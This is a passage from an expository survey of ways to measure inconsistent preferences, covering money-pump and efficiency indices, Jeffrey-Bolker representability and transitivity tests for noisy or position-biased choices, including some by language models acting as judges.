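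The swaps index doesn't show how much the agent loses by choosing badly, since d may be almost as good as a. The index would also change if the researcher added near-duplicates of a to the menu. For budgets, which contain infinitely many bundles, Apesteguia and Ballester measure the size of the affordable region that the consumer should have preferred.

### Sets X and Y as purchases

Computing the minimum cost index is a weighted version of the feedback arc set problem. An arrow runs from each purchased bundle to every bundle the consumer could have afforded instead, weighted by how much the consumer would have saved by switching. The index is the smallest total weight of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, divided by total spending.

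*Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* (Shiozawa 2015) shows how to turn any pattern of arrows into purchases. Applied to set X, the construction uses six goods, one for each option, and six purchases, each of one unit of a different good. When the consumer buys good *a*, the price of *a* is $2, the price of each good to which the agent prefers *a* is $1, and the price of each good that the agent prefers to *a* is $3. The other five purchases follow the same rule. Every preference in the set then becomes a revealed preference with a strength of $1, and total spending is $12.

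| | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Houtman–Maks index | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Efficiency index | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Money pump index of every cycle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most a trader can extract, using each purchase once | $6 | $6 |
| Minimum cost index | 1/12 = 0.08 | 2/12 = 0.17 |

The minimum cost in dollars equals the reversal distance. Y is also worse by the Houtman–Maks index, because dropping the purchase of either a or f repairs X, while repairing Y requires dropping one purchase from each triad. The efficiency index and both versions of the money pump don't distinguish the two sets. They are more useful when some contradictions involve more money than others.

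### What an efficiency of 0.8 means

Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to the common reading among economists that an efficiency index of 0.8 means the consumer wastes 20% of her income. He argues that waste means achieving some goal at too high a cost, and her choices fit no utility function that could define the goal. The goal could instead be to get the same bundles for less money, but the saving may then differ from 20%. In his example, a consumer makes two $1 purchases and has an index of 0.8. Buying each bundle at the other's prices would cost $1.30 in total instead of $2, a saving of 35%.

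Polisson and Quah defend a narrower reading, which the first example illustrates. Any utility function ranks one of the two bundles at least as high as the other. When the consumer bought the lower-ranked bundle (or either, if they tie), she could have spent $4 instead of $5 without losing any utility. So whatever her utility function, she could have saved 20% on at least one purchase. For at least one utility function, 20% is also the most she could have saved on any purchase. Echenique accepts this reading, but it is much weaker than the claim that she wastes a fifth of her income.

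He also argues that the index is a poor guide to who is more consistent. In Echenique's example, two consumers each make ten purchases. Alice follows one set of tastes nine times and a different set once, while Bob alternates between the two. Both have an index of 0.8. Alice seems much closer to having a single utility function, and the Houtman–Maks index reflects this, at 0.9 for her and 0.5 for Bob. He constructs another case in which a consumer's two sets of tastes move further apart while her efficiency index rises. The money pump index has the same problem in that case.

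The efficiency index can also miss a violation completely, because it breaks each cycle at the purchase where switching to the next bundle would have saved the least. Echenique, Lee and Shum describe a cycle of three purchases that can cost 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. The next bundle in the cycle would have cost the same at each of the first two purchases, and one cent at the third. Even the smallest cut to the budgets breaks the ties, so the efficiency index is 1. The minimum cost is also zero, because removing a tie costs nothing. Yet the money pump index is 0.99/1.20 = 0.825.

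*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes such indices as training penalties for language models, shows how to avoid this problem. If the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent always spends its whole budget, exact ties have probability zero, and the index is 1 only for consistent choices. The money pump index is positive for every violation, but Andrews points out that it can jump after a tiny change in what the agent buys. Chen, Lanier and Quah proved that no index for purchases can be both accurate and continuous.

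### Computing the indices

The efficiency index is probably popular partly because it is easy to calculate. In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues give a fast exact method for calculating it and prove that Varian's version, which shrinks each budget by a different proportion, is NP-hard to calculate. The Houtman–Maks index, which depends on the largest consistent subset of the data, is hard even to approximate, because no fast method can guarantee a consistent subset within any fixed factor of the largest one unless P = NP.

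The money pump index is hard to compute for long records because they can contain so many cycles. Echenique and colleagues calculate that 26 purchases could form about 4.4 × 10²⁵ cycles. Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, notes that they therefore checked only cycles of two, three or four purchases. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved that the mean and median over all cycles are computationally hard to calculate. The largest single pump is much easier to calculate, and Lanier and colleagues calculate their total with a linear program.

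Shiozawa's construction also proves that computing the minimum cost index is NP-hard, since a fast method for computing it from purchase data would also solve every feedback arc set problem quickly. In practice, the index can often still be computed. Dean and Martin translated the computation into a standard covering problem, for which good software exists, and could handle purchase records about ten times as large as earlier methods.

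### How much do households lose?

Echenique and colleagues studied two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. Although 396 of the households made inconsistent purchases at least once, the typical money pump was worth only about 6% of food spending, or roughly $12.80 a month. Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent and the recorded prices slightly wrong, but their test tends to reject too rarely.

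Dean and Martin found an average minimum cost index of only 0.16% for 977 households in Denver, and a maximum of 2.68%. They counted only the cheapest way to remove the cycles and divided its cost by all the spending in the record, so the gap between 6% and 0.16% doesn't mean that the Denver households were forty times as consistent. Simulated households that chose at random from the same budgets averaged just 0.45%, so the real households were more consistent than random choosers, but by much less than 0.16% suggests on its own. When Dean and Martin pooled the purchases of 30 households and treated them as one consumer, the index rose to about 12%, compared with 8.12% for pools of random choosers.

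### Does a cycle have to cause a loss?

The agent that paid $3 for its own ticket looked only one trade ahead. If it knows the three offers in advance, it can avoid the money pump by working backwards. If it reaches the third trade with b, it will pay for a. Accepting b at the second trade therefore means ending up with a, and it prefers to keep c. So it pays $1 for c at the first trade and refuses the second, which leaves it with a holiday it prefers to the original one.

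A different series of offers catches this agent too. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a pump of this kind, in which the payment comes first. The agent again has a ticket for a, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

1. It can pay $1 to keep a.
2. If it refuses, it can swap a for b at no charge.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap a for c at no charge.

The agent would take c at the last stage, because it prefers c to a. So at the second stage it would be choosing between b and c, and would take b. At the first stage it is therefore choosing between b and keeping a for $1, and it prefers a even after paying. It pays a dollar for a ticket that it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. This agent loses $1, while the agent without foresight loses $3 per round, so the loss from the same preferences depends on how the agent makes decisions.

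An agent can avoid even this loss by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson (2022) argues against it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The difficulty is that at the last stage the agent has to turn down c, which it prefers, because of offers that no longer exist. But an agent that can bind itself to a plan, or has a rule against completing a pump, need not lose any money. Such an agent's behaviour depends on its history. In the online discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, one contributor objects that these arguments assume an agent cares only about its final state. An agent may also care about how it got there, in which case "a after three payments" is a different option from the one it started with.

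*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes the claim that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy is one that does worse than another available strategy, such as paying to keep a ticket one already owns. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* refers to a large family of theorems that support such claims. Thornley replies that none of the theorems usually cited states this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states only that preferences have an expected-utility representation exactly when they satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity. It doesn't state that violating an axiom makes an agent worse off.

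Thornley mainly disputes completeness. Suppose an agent neither prefers one of a and b to the other nor is indifferent between them. A trader could persuade it to swap a plus a dollar for b, and then b for a, leaving it a dollar poorer. Gustafsson finds the money-pump argument for completeness compelling, and critics of Thornley argue that a trader can get such an agent to make whichever trades are profitable for the trader. But the agent can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule it refuses the second swap, and refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences.

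The rule doesn't work as well for cycles. When a, b and c are all available, the agent prefers another of them to whichever one it picks, so a plan can save its money only by making it turn down something it prefers. The argument against cycles is therefore stronger than the argument against missing comparisons, though neither proves that a loss will occur. This is a good reason to leave missing comparisons out of a measure of loss unless the agent's actual trades show that they cause losses.

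### Loss without a trader

A money pump can measure inconsistency even if no one ever exploits the consumer. Echenique, Lee and Shum call their trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real markets exploit inconsistent consumers. The amount pumped is also what the consumer could have saved. In the first example, she could have bought the same two bundles for $8 instead of $10 by swapping the dates of the two purchases.

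Lanier and colleagues make the connection exact. For any utility function measured in dollars, the consumer's shortfall at each purchase is the extra utility, after subtracting what she pays, that she could have had without spending more. The smallest possible total shortfall, over all utility functions, equals the most that a trader could extract without losing money on any purchase.

No utility function can make the total shortfall smaller than the trader's profit. At each purchase, the shortfall is at least the net value of the bundle the trader buys minus the net value of the bundle the consumer buys. Over the whole record, the trader buys the same bundles as the consumer in a different order, so their utilities cancel in the sum. This leaves the consumer's spending minus the trader's, which is the trader's profit. Lanier and colleagues also prove that some utility function makes the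 total shortfall equal to this profit. The money pump therefore measures fit as well as loss, just as the neutral rate for betting prices is also a distance from the nearest probability function.

The dollar amount is much less informative for a preference set without prices. If an agent has stated what it would pay for each swap, the sum around a cycle measures how far those statements are from fitting any set of dollar values, even if the agent never trades. Sets X and Y have no stated prices, so their $6 comes entirely from the assumption that each swap is worth a dollar.

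## Distance from a Jeffrey-Bolker representation

The measures so far treat options as unrelated, but many are logically related. "A holiday in France or Italy" covers two narrower options, and an agent's opinion of those two limits how it can consistently rank the broader one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory around such relations, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences fit it. A set of preferences can be transitive and still not fit Jeffrey's theory.

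### Desirability as a weighted average

In Jeffrey's theory the options are propositions. An agent prefers A to B when it would rather learn that A is true than that B is true. Every proposition has both a probability P and a desirability U. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The swimmer may or may not get cramp, so the desirability of the swim is an average of the desirabilities of a swim with cramp and a swim without, weighted by how likely each is if the swim takes place. In general, if A and B can't both be true,

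U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In a Jeffrey-Bolker representation, if A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. If A has probability 0.1 and desirability 10, and B has probability 0.3 and desirability 2, then "A or B" has desirability (0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 2)/(0.1 + 0.3) = 4. The weights always come from the propositions' own probabilities. Other theories require the agent to rank gambles such as "fine weather tomorrow if this coin lands heads", even though a coin can't control the weather.

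The act that would be better news isn't always the better choice. Broome discusses a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets nothing. Suppose they act alike 90% of the time. Then "I act nicely" has a desirability of 4.5 and "I act nastily" only 1.6, yet each twin gets more by acting nastily, whatever the other does. A researcher who mixes questions about news with questions about what to do may therefore mistake consistent preferences for contradictory ones.

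### Bolker's conditions

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gave conditions that guarantee a representation of this kind. The propositions must form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. This means that the agent can combine them freely with "and", "or" and "not", and can always split a possible proposition into two narrower ones. The preferences, which leave out the impossible proposition, must then satisfy four conditions:

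- Ordering: they are complete and transitive.
- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, it ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If it is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
- Impartiality: suppose A, B and C are incompatible with each other, and the agent is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C. If it is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", it must also be indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D incompatible with A and B.
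- Continuity: if A ranks strictly between B and C, and a series of propositions grows or shrinks towards A, then the later members of the series also rank strictly between B and C.

Ordering and continuity make it possible to use real numbers. Averaging puts "A or B" between A and B, and it excludes propositions with zero probability, since adding such a proposition to A would leave A's desirability unchanged.

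Impartiality makes the weights behave like probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally desirable and C is better. The more probable A is, the less C improves "A or C". So if "A or C" and "B or C" are equally desirable, A and B must be equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whatever the third proposition is. Now suppose an agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", but prefers "B or D" to "A or D" for some bad D. The second preference implies that B is more probable than A. These preferences are compatible with ordering and averaging, but no probabilities fit them. Bolker concludes in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that averaging alone is too general for decision theory.

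### Testing a finite preference set

Bolker's conditions require an atomless algebra, which contains infinitely many propositions, so no finite set of preferences can satisfy them. A researcher can instead ask whether the agent's preferences can be extended to a larger ordering that satisfies them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be coherently extendible in this way. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, likewise finds completeness and atomlessness plausible as requirements of rationality if they only have to hold in some possible extension of the agent's preferences.

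The test needs only finitely many numbers. If the options are built from k basic statements, those statements divide the possibilities into at most 2ᵏ cells. For example, two statements give up to four cells: both true, only the first, only the second, and neither. The preference set is extendible exactly when we can give every cell a positive probability and a desirability so that the options' probability-weighted average desirabilities match all the comparisons. Given such numbers, we can keep splitting each cell without end by details the agent doesn't care about, such as the results of coin tosses, to get an atomless algebra. Conversely, any representation of the larger ordering gives us numbers for the cells.

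Domotor (1978), in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*, found conditions that refer to the preferences alone, for an agent that has ranked every possible proposition in a finite algebra. Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of such theories, restates the main one, called projectivity. Write

[A, B] = P(A)P(B)(U(B) − U(A)),

which is positive exactly when the agent prefers B to A. Suppose a sum of products

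[A₁, B₁][C₁, D₁] + … + [Aₙ, Bₙ][Cₙ, Dₙ]

equals zero. Suppose also that the agent ranks every Bᵢ at least as high as Aᵢ, with Bₙ strictly above Aₙ, and ranks Dᵢ at least as high as Cᵢ in every product except perhaps the last. Then it must rank Cₙ at least as high as Dₙ. Otherwise the last product would be positive and none of the others negative, so they could not add up to zero.

To test preferences without knowing P and U, we need sums that are zero whatever P and U are. One of them holds for any four propositions:

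[A, B][C, D] + [B, C][A, D] + [C, A][B, D] = 0.

If an agent preferred B to A, C to B, A to C, and D to all three, every factor here would be positive, which is impossible. So this sum rules out a cyclic triad below a fourth option. Domotor proved that projectivity is necessary and sufficient, but Fishburn thinks it has little intuitive appeal. The sums can have any number of terms, so searching for numbers to assign to the cells is usually more practical.

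### Counting the changes

The distance from a Jeffrey-Bolker representation is the smallest number of comparisons we must change for some assignment of probabilities and desirabilities to reproduce the whole set. A change can reverse a preference, turn it into a tie, or break a tie. This distance is never below the reversal distance, because desirability is a utility function. The two are equal when all the options are incompatible with each other, since we can then give them equal probabilities and any desirabilities we like. If the agent will get exactly one of the six options in sets X and Y, the distances are still 1 and 2.

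The smallest example in which the two measures differ has three options. Suppose A and B are incompatible, and an agent prefers "A or B" to A, A to B, and "A or B" to B. These preferences are transitive, and the scores 3, 2 and 1 represent them, so the reversal distance is 0. But a Jeffrey-Bolker representation must make the value of "A or B" a weighted average of the values of A and B, which can't be greater than both. Reversing the preference for "A or B" over A puts "A or B" in the middle, so the distance from a Jeffrey-Bolker representation is 1.

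A set of preferences can violate averaging even if the agent has never compared A with B. Preferring "A or B" to A and also to B is enough, because the better of the two must be at least as good as "A or B". Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, describe a similar hidden conflict in choices over time. Their agent chooses between sequences of fruit, and its ranking of two sequences should stay the same when the same fruit is added to the start of both, delaying the rest by a day. It prefers apple-then-x to banana-then-y, and banana-then-x to apple-then-y, which together imply that it prefers x to y. Its choices with cherries and dragonfruit in place of apple and banana imply that it prefers y to x. No sequence appears in two comparisons, so the comparisons contain no cycle.

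Averaging excludes most rankings when the options overlap. Take three incompatible propositions A, B and C, together with "A or B", "B or C" and "A or C". Of the 720 strict rankings of these six options, only 24 are representable. If A is above B and B is above C, averaging forces the order A, "A or B", B, "B or C", C. This leaves four places for "A or C", each possible with suitable probabilities. The other five orders of A, B and C also allow four rankings each.

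Suppose an agent's preferences form the ranking A, B, C, "A or B", "B or C", "A or C", from best to worst. Their reversal distance is 0, but their distance from a Jeffrey-Bolker representation is 4. In any representation, the worst of A, B and C can't be more desirable than either "or" option that includes it, so two preferences must change. The third "or" option must be at least as desirable as the worse of its two members, and therefore as the worst of A, B and C, so two more must change. Four changes are enough, because they can produce the representable ranking A, "A or B", B, "B or C", "A or C", C.

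An agent may give such answers because it understands "or" differently. Fishburn asks why someone who can make A happen should regard "A or B" as worse than A. A guest offered tea or coffee, for example, can take the tea. On Jeffrey's reading, "I have tea or coffee" is news whose desirability depends on how likely the guest is to get each. If the questions don't make this reading clear, some answers about offers of a choice will be counted as failures of averaging.

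### Why the distance is hard to compute

Let V(A) = P(A)U(A). Like probability, V is additive, so V(A or B) = V(A) + V(B) when A and B are incompatible. The agent prefers A to B when V(A)/P(A) > V(B)/P(B), or

V(A)P(B) > V(B)P(A).

Each of the four terms is a sum of unknown numbers for the cells, so every comparison gives a quadratic inequality. If we knew the probabilities, the inequalities would be linear in V and a linear program could check them quickly. The same would be true if we knew V and had to find P. With both unknown, even averaging two correct solutions can give a wrong one. Suppose A and B cover all the possibilities and the agent prefers A:

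- One solution gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and desirabilities of 1 and 0.
- Another gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and desirabilities of 101 and 100.
- Averaging the values of P and V gives each a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of 11 for A and 90 for B.

A closely related problem is deciding whether a list of comparisons between conditional probabilities can all be true. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) proves that this is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most researchers believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. If so, standard methods for NP-complete problems would not be enough, as *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (2023) points out.

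Testing a finite preference set is a special case of that problem. We can rescale the desirabilities to lie between 0 and 1 and treat U(A) as the probability of some good event G if A is true. Each preference then compares the probability of G given one proposition with its probability given another. Because G is the same in every comparison, the special case may be easier, so the hardness proof doesn't show whether it is hard. Finding the fewest changes that would make the set representable is NP-hard, however, because for incompatible options it is the same as finding the reversal distance.

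Upper and lower bounds are easier to get than the exact distance, as they are for the reversal distance. Here the lower bound can include failures of averaging as well as cycles, as long as no two of those counted share a comparison.

### Why misfit in desirability units is not well defined

Instead of counting wrong comparisons, one might add up how wrong they are in units of desirability. But Bolker's uniqueness theorem shows that the preferences don't determine those units. If P and U represent an ordering, so do

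P′ = P × (cU + d) and U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d),

as long as ad − bc > 0, cU + d is positive for every proposition, and the new probabilities add up to 1. The new functions still satisfy the averaging formula, because P′ = cV + dP and P′U′ = aV + bP are both additive. They also preserve every preference, because U′ rises whenever U does. Mathematicians call this change in U a fractional linear transformation. (London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, allow only changes of unit and zero point, but Broome explains that this restriction is correct only when desirability has no upper or lower limit.)

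The transformation can change beliefs considerably. *Probability is real and value is complex*, an online essay, gives the example of a traveller who can take a left or a right path in one of two worlds. In Left World, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the right path is worth 0.5 and the left path −0.5. Before the transformation, Left World is 50% likely whichever path the traveller takes. After a transformation with a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = −1/2, it is 29% likely if the traveller goes left and 67% likely if the traveller goes right. The preferences stay the same, including the preference for going left.

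The next example shows how this affects a measure of misfit. Exactly one of A, B and C is true. All three rows of the table represent the same ordering. One agent has that ordering except that it prefers B to "A or B", and another has it except that it prefers "B or C" to B. The last two columns give the size of each agent's mistake as a share of the gap between the best and worst propositions.

| P(A), P(B), P(C) | U(A), U(B), U(C) | First agent's mistake | Second agent's mistake |
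|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 0, −1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 2/3, 0, −2 | 15% | 25% |
| 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 2, 0, −2/3 | 25% | 15% |

Which agent looks worse depends on the row. The second row uses c = 1/2, and moving c closer to 1 makes the first agent's mistake as small as we like. So a search for the smallest misfit would approach zero even though one comparison remains wrong. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) finds the same trade-off in a related theory, where the probabilities that fit an ordering range from pessimistic to optimistic and the utilities change to compensate.

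The quantity [A, B] from Domotor's condition partly solves the problem. A fractional linear transformation multiplies it by the same factor, ad − bc, for every pair, so the relative sizes of mistakes don't change. In the example, both mistakes have size 1/9 in every row. But this measure gives very little weight to improbable propositions, and a finite preference set usually has many other representations that aren't related by fractional linear transformations. Counting changed comparisons avoids the problem, because two representations of the same ordering get exactly the same comparisons wrong.

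### A kind of utility that allows cycles

The distance also depends on the kind of representation one is trying to reach. Fishburn argues that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings. One of his examples has four equally likely states and four acts:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
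| Act 2 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Act 3 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Act 4 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Each act pays more than the next in three of the four states, and act 4 does the same against act 1. Someone who prefers the act that is more likely to pay more therefore has preferences that form a cycle through all four acts. An expected utility maximizer would be indifferent between the acts, since each gives the same chances of the same prizes.

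Fishburn represents cyclic preferences with a function φ of two options. The agent prefers x to y exactly when φ(x, y) > 0. The function is skew-symmetric, so φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). It is also bilinear, so its value for two lotteries is the probability-weighted average of its values for the possible pairs of prizes. Ordinary expected utility is the special case φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Germain Kreweras described this representation in 1961, and *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* (Fishburn 1988) gave axioms for it.

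Without lotteries, every list of pairwise preferences fits this kind of representation, because we can set φ to 1 when the agent prefers the first option, −1 when it prefers the second, and 0 for a tie. Sets X and Y are therefore at distance 0, and so is an agent that answers by tossing a coin. With lotteries, some lists don't fit. If an agent prefers both a and b to c, bilinearity requires it to prefer any lottery between a and b to c. An agent with these preferences that would rather have c than a coin toss between a and b is at distance 1.

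### Describing the options more finely

Another way to remove a cycle is to treat an option that appears in two comparisons as two different options. Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) describes Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks refusing the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences are a cyclic triad if "home" is one option. But if "home after refusing the mountains" and "home after refusing Rome" are separate options, he has a consistent ranking: home after refusing Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home after refusing the mountains.

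Sobel (1997) claims in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism* that what a rational agent would choose from each pair of options can cycle, because the pair on offer can affect what an option is like, but that preferences in the sense of actual valuations can't. If Sobel is right, a cycle in a list of choices is evidence of incoherent valuations only if the options stay the same from one pair to the next.

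Redescribing options without limits would make any set of answers representable. If we describe each of six options partly by the alternative that the agent turned down or lost, we get 30 options, each of which appears in only one comparison, so no cycle is possible. The 30 options can also be incompatible propositions, so the distance from a Jeffrey-Bolker representation is zero whatever the agent answered. The distance therefore has no meaning until the researcher has fixed how to describe the options.

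Philosophers disagree about when to treat two outcomes as different. Broome would do so only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might qualify, but the mere fact that Rome was the alternative wouldn't. Researchers then have to judge which differences make a preference rational, and those who disagree can get different distances from the same answers. James Dreier distinguishes outcomes whenever the agent cares about the difference. This avoids judging the agent's values, but if a cycle is enough evidence that the agent cares, any cycle can be explained away. A researcher can look for further evidence in Maurice's other choices. If he fears seeming cowardly, that should also affect whether he would refuse a parachute jump to stay at home.

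In Jeffrey's theory, splitting a proposition into finer versions doesn't remove the original. "Maurice stays at home" still has a single desirability, the weighted average of the desirabilities of its finer versions. Adding those versions to the list therefore can't repair a cycle unless the researcher also replaces "home" with them in the recorded comparisons. London and Mohseni add a related rule for agents that think about an option in more detail. The option's present desirability must equal the average that the agent expects after distinguishing its finer versions, so the agent can't expect more detail to make the option look better overall.

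A researcher can also count each split as a change, just like a reversal. Maurice's triad needs one split or one reversal, so splitting has no advantage there. But suppose an agent ranks ten trips consistently, prefers staying at home to each of the best five, and prefers each of the worst five to staying at home. Repairing this set takes either five reversals or one split of "home" into two options, one ranked above all the trips and one below them. The split explains more with fewer changes, but the researcher should still test it on trips that the agent hasn't yet compared with staying at home.

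## Telling incoherent preferences from noisy choices

The measures so far treat each comparison as having one answer. But people and language models often give a different answer when asked the same question again. If some answers are mistakes, a single round of answers can contain cycles even when the agent has a consistent ranking.

### Cycles from errors alone

Suppose an agent ranks a above b and b above c, but gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Its answers form a cyclic triad in two cases:

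- It gets a against c wrong and the other two right, with probability e(1 − e)².
- It gets a against c right and the other two wrong, with probability e²(1 − e).

These add up to e(1 − e)[(1 − e) + e] = e(1 − e). An error rate of 10% makes 9% of triads cyclic, and an error rate of 20% makes 16% cyclic. An agent that tosses a coin for every answer has an error rate of 50%, yet only 25% of its triads are cyclic. A cyclic share of 5% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because it is a fifth of the chance level.

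In set Y, 2 of the 20 triads are cyclic. An agent with a consistent ranking and an error rate of 11% would produce about the same share on average. Repeating the questions distinguishes the two cases, because set Y's cycles recur every time, while random errors fall on different pairs each time. If an agent with a consistent ranking and an error rate of 10% answers each question nine times, its majority answer is wrong for about 0.09% of pairs. Using the majority answers therefore reduces the expected share of cyclic triads from 9% to about 0.09%.

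Repeating questions also gives a rough estimate of how many cycles to expect from errors alone. If each answer is wrong with probability e, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is twice the expected share of cyclic triads. So if 18% of answers change on repetition, errors alone would make about 9% of triads cyclic. This estimate assumes that all pairs are equally hard, and it can be too low when they aren't. For example, an agent that is certain about a against c but chooses at random whenever b is involved changes a third of its answers on average. The estimate would be 17% cyclic triads, but the true share is 25%.

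If a language model always gives its most likely answer, repeating a question doesn't show how noisy its choices are. Researchers can instead use the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, if those are available.

### Position bias

An agent may also choose an option because of where it appears in the question. Suppose an agent always picks the first option. If the researcher orders each pair at random, every answer is in effect a coin toss, so 25% of triads are cyclic. If the researcher always lists the options alphabetically, the same agent appears to have a perfectly consistent alphabetical ranking.

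The usual remedy for position bias is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the results. An agent that always picks the first option then scores 50% on every pair, which looks like indifference. If the agent chooses by position in a share k of cases and otherwise picks option a with probability p, the average is k/2 + (1 − k)p. This is closer to one half than p is, but on the same side of it.

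The effect of position can vary a good deal between pairs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines how language models choose between texts, some of which they wrote themselves. Position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices for product descriptions it had written, compared with 26% for the other descriptions. This lowered the rate at which it chose its own descriptions from 83% to 63%.

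Averaging can't reveal a preference that the judge doesn't have. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older models compare answers to the same instructions and averaged the judgements over both orders of presentation. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements were non-transitive in 21% to 23% of cases, close to the rate expected from coin tosses. The rate for GPT-4-Turbo was 4% to 8%, and highest when the three answers came from models of similar ability. Xu and colleagues found that position bias contributed a lot to these cycles but was not the only cause.

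Another remedy is to estimate the order bias. In the Bradley–Terry model, each option has a score s, and the log odds of choosing a over b equal s(a) − s(b). *DIAL* (2026) adds an effect β for the order of presentation, so the log odds are s(a) − s(b) + β when a comes first and s(a) − s(b) − β when it comes second. Averaging the two log odds cancels β. Averaging the probabilities does not cancel it. For example, if s(a) − s(b) = 2 and β = 2, the agent picks a 98% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 74%, but the rate without the bias would be 88%.

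### Models of noisy choice

Let P(a,b) be the probability that the agent chooses a over b. Two conditions extend transitivity to such probabilities. Both apply whenever P(a,b) and P(b,c) are at least one half:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(a,c) to be at least one half as well.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(a,c) to be at least as large as the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c).

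The weak condition holds exactly when the agent's majority choices fit a ranking, possibly with ties. The strong condition also requires that preferences don't become less reliable as options get further apart in the ranking.

Both conditions follow from a common kind of independent-noise utility model. Each option has a fixed score, and the agent compares the scores after adding random noise to each. Examples include the Bradley–Terry model and, with normally distributed noise, the Thurstone model. If the noise has the same distribution for every option, the chance of choosing a over b depends only on the difference between their scores and never falls as that difference grows. When a scores at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, the difference between a and c is at least as large as either of the other two differences, so strong stochastic transitivity holds.

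An agent's ranking can also change from one occasion to the next. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. The places are the alumni centre (a), the library (b) and the coffee shop (c). She chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a two thirds of the time each, so her majority choices form a cycle. But she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the closer place. Her ranking is abc on Mondays, bca on Wednesdays and cab on Fridays. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a.

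Such a mixture of rankings can't produce every pattern of choices. For any three options it must satisfy the triangle inequality

P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1.

A single ranking satisfies this condition, because if it puts a above b and b above c, it also puts a above c. A mixture of rankings must satisfy it too, because its choice probabilities are averages over those rankings. The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly at the limit. Another student's adviser chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 70% of the time. His majority choices fit a ranking, but the sum is 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce them.

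| Agent | P(a,b) | P(b,c) | P(a,c) | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Triangle inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | holds | holds | hold |
| Ranks abc, with 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | holds | holds | hold |
| First adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | fails | hold |
| Second adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | holds | fails | fail |
| Cyclic preferences, no errors | 100% | 100% | 0% | fails | fails | fail |

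With up to five options, choice probabilities fit a mixture of rankings exactly when they satisfy the triangle inequalities. With six or more, some choice probabilities satisfy all the inequalities but still don't fit any mixture. A researcher can instead list every ranking and use a linear program to look for weights on the rankings that reproduce the choice probabilities.

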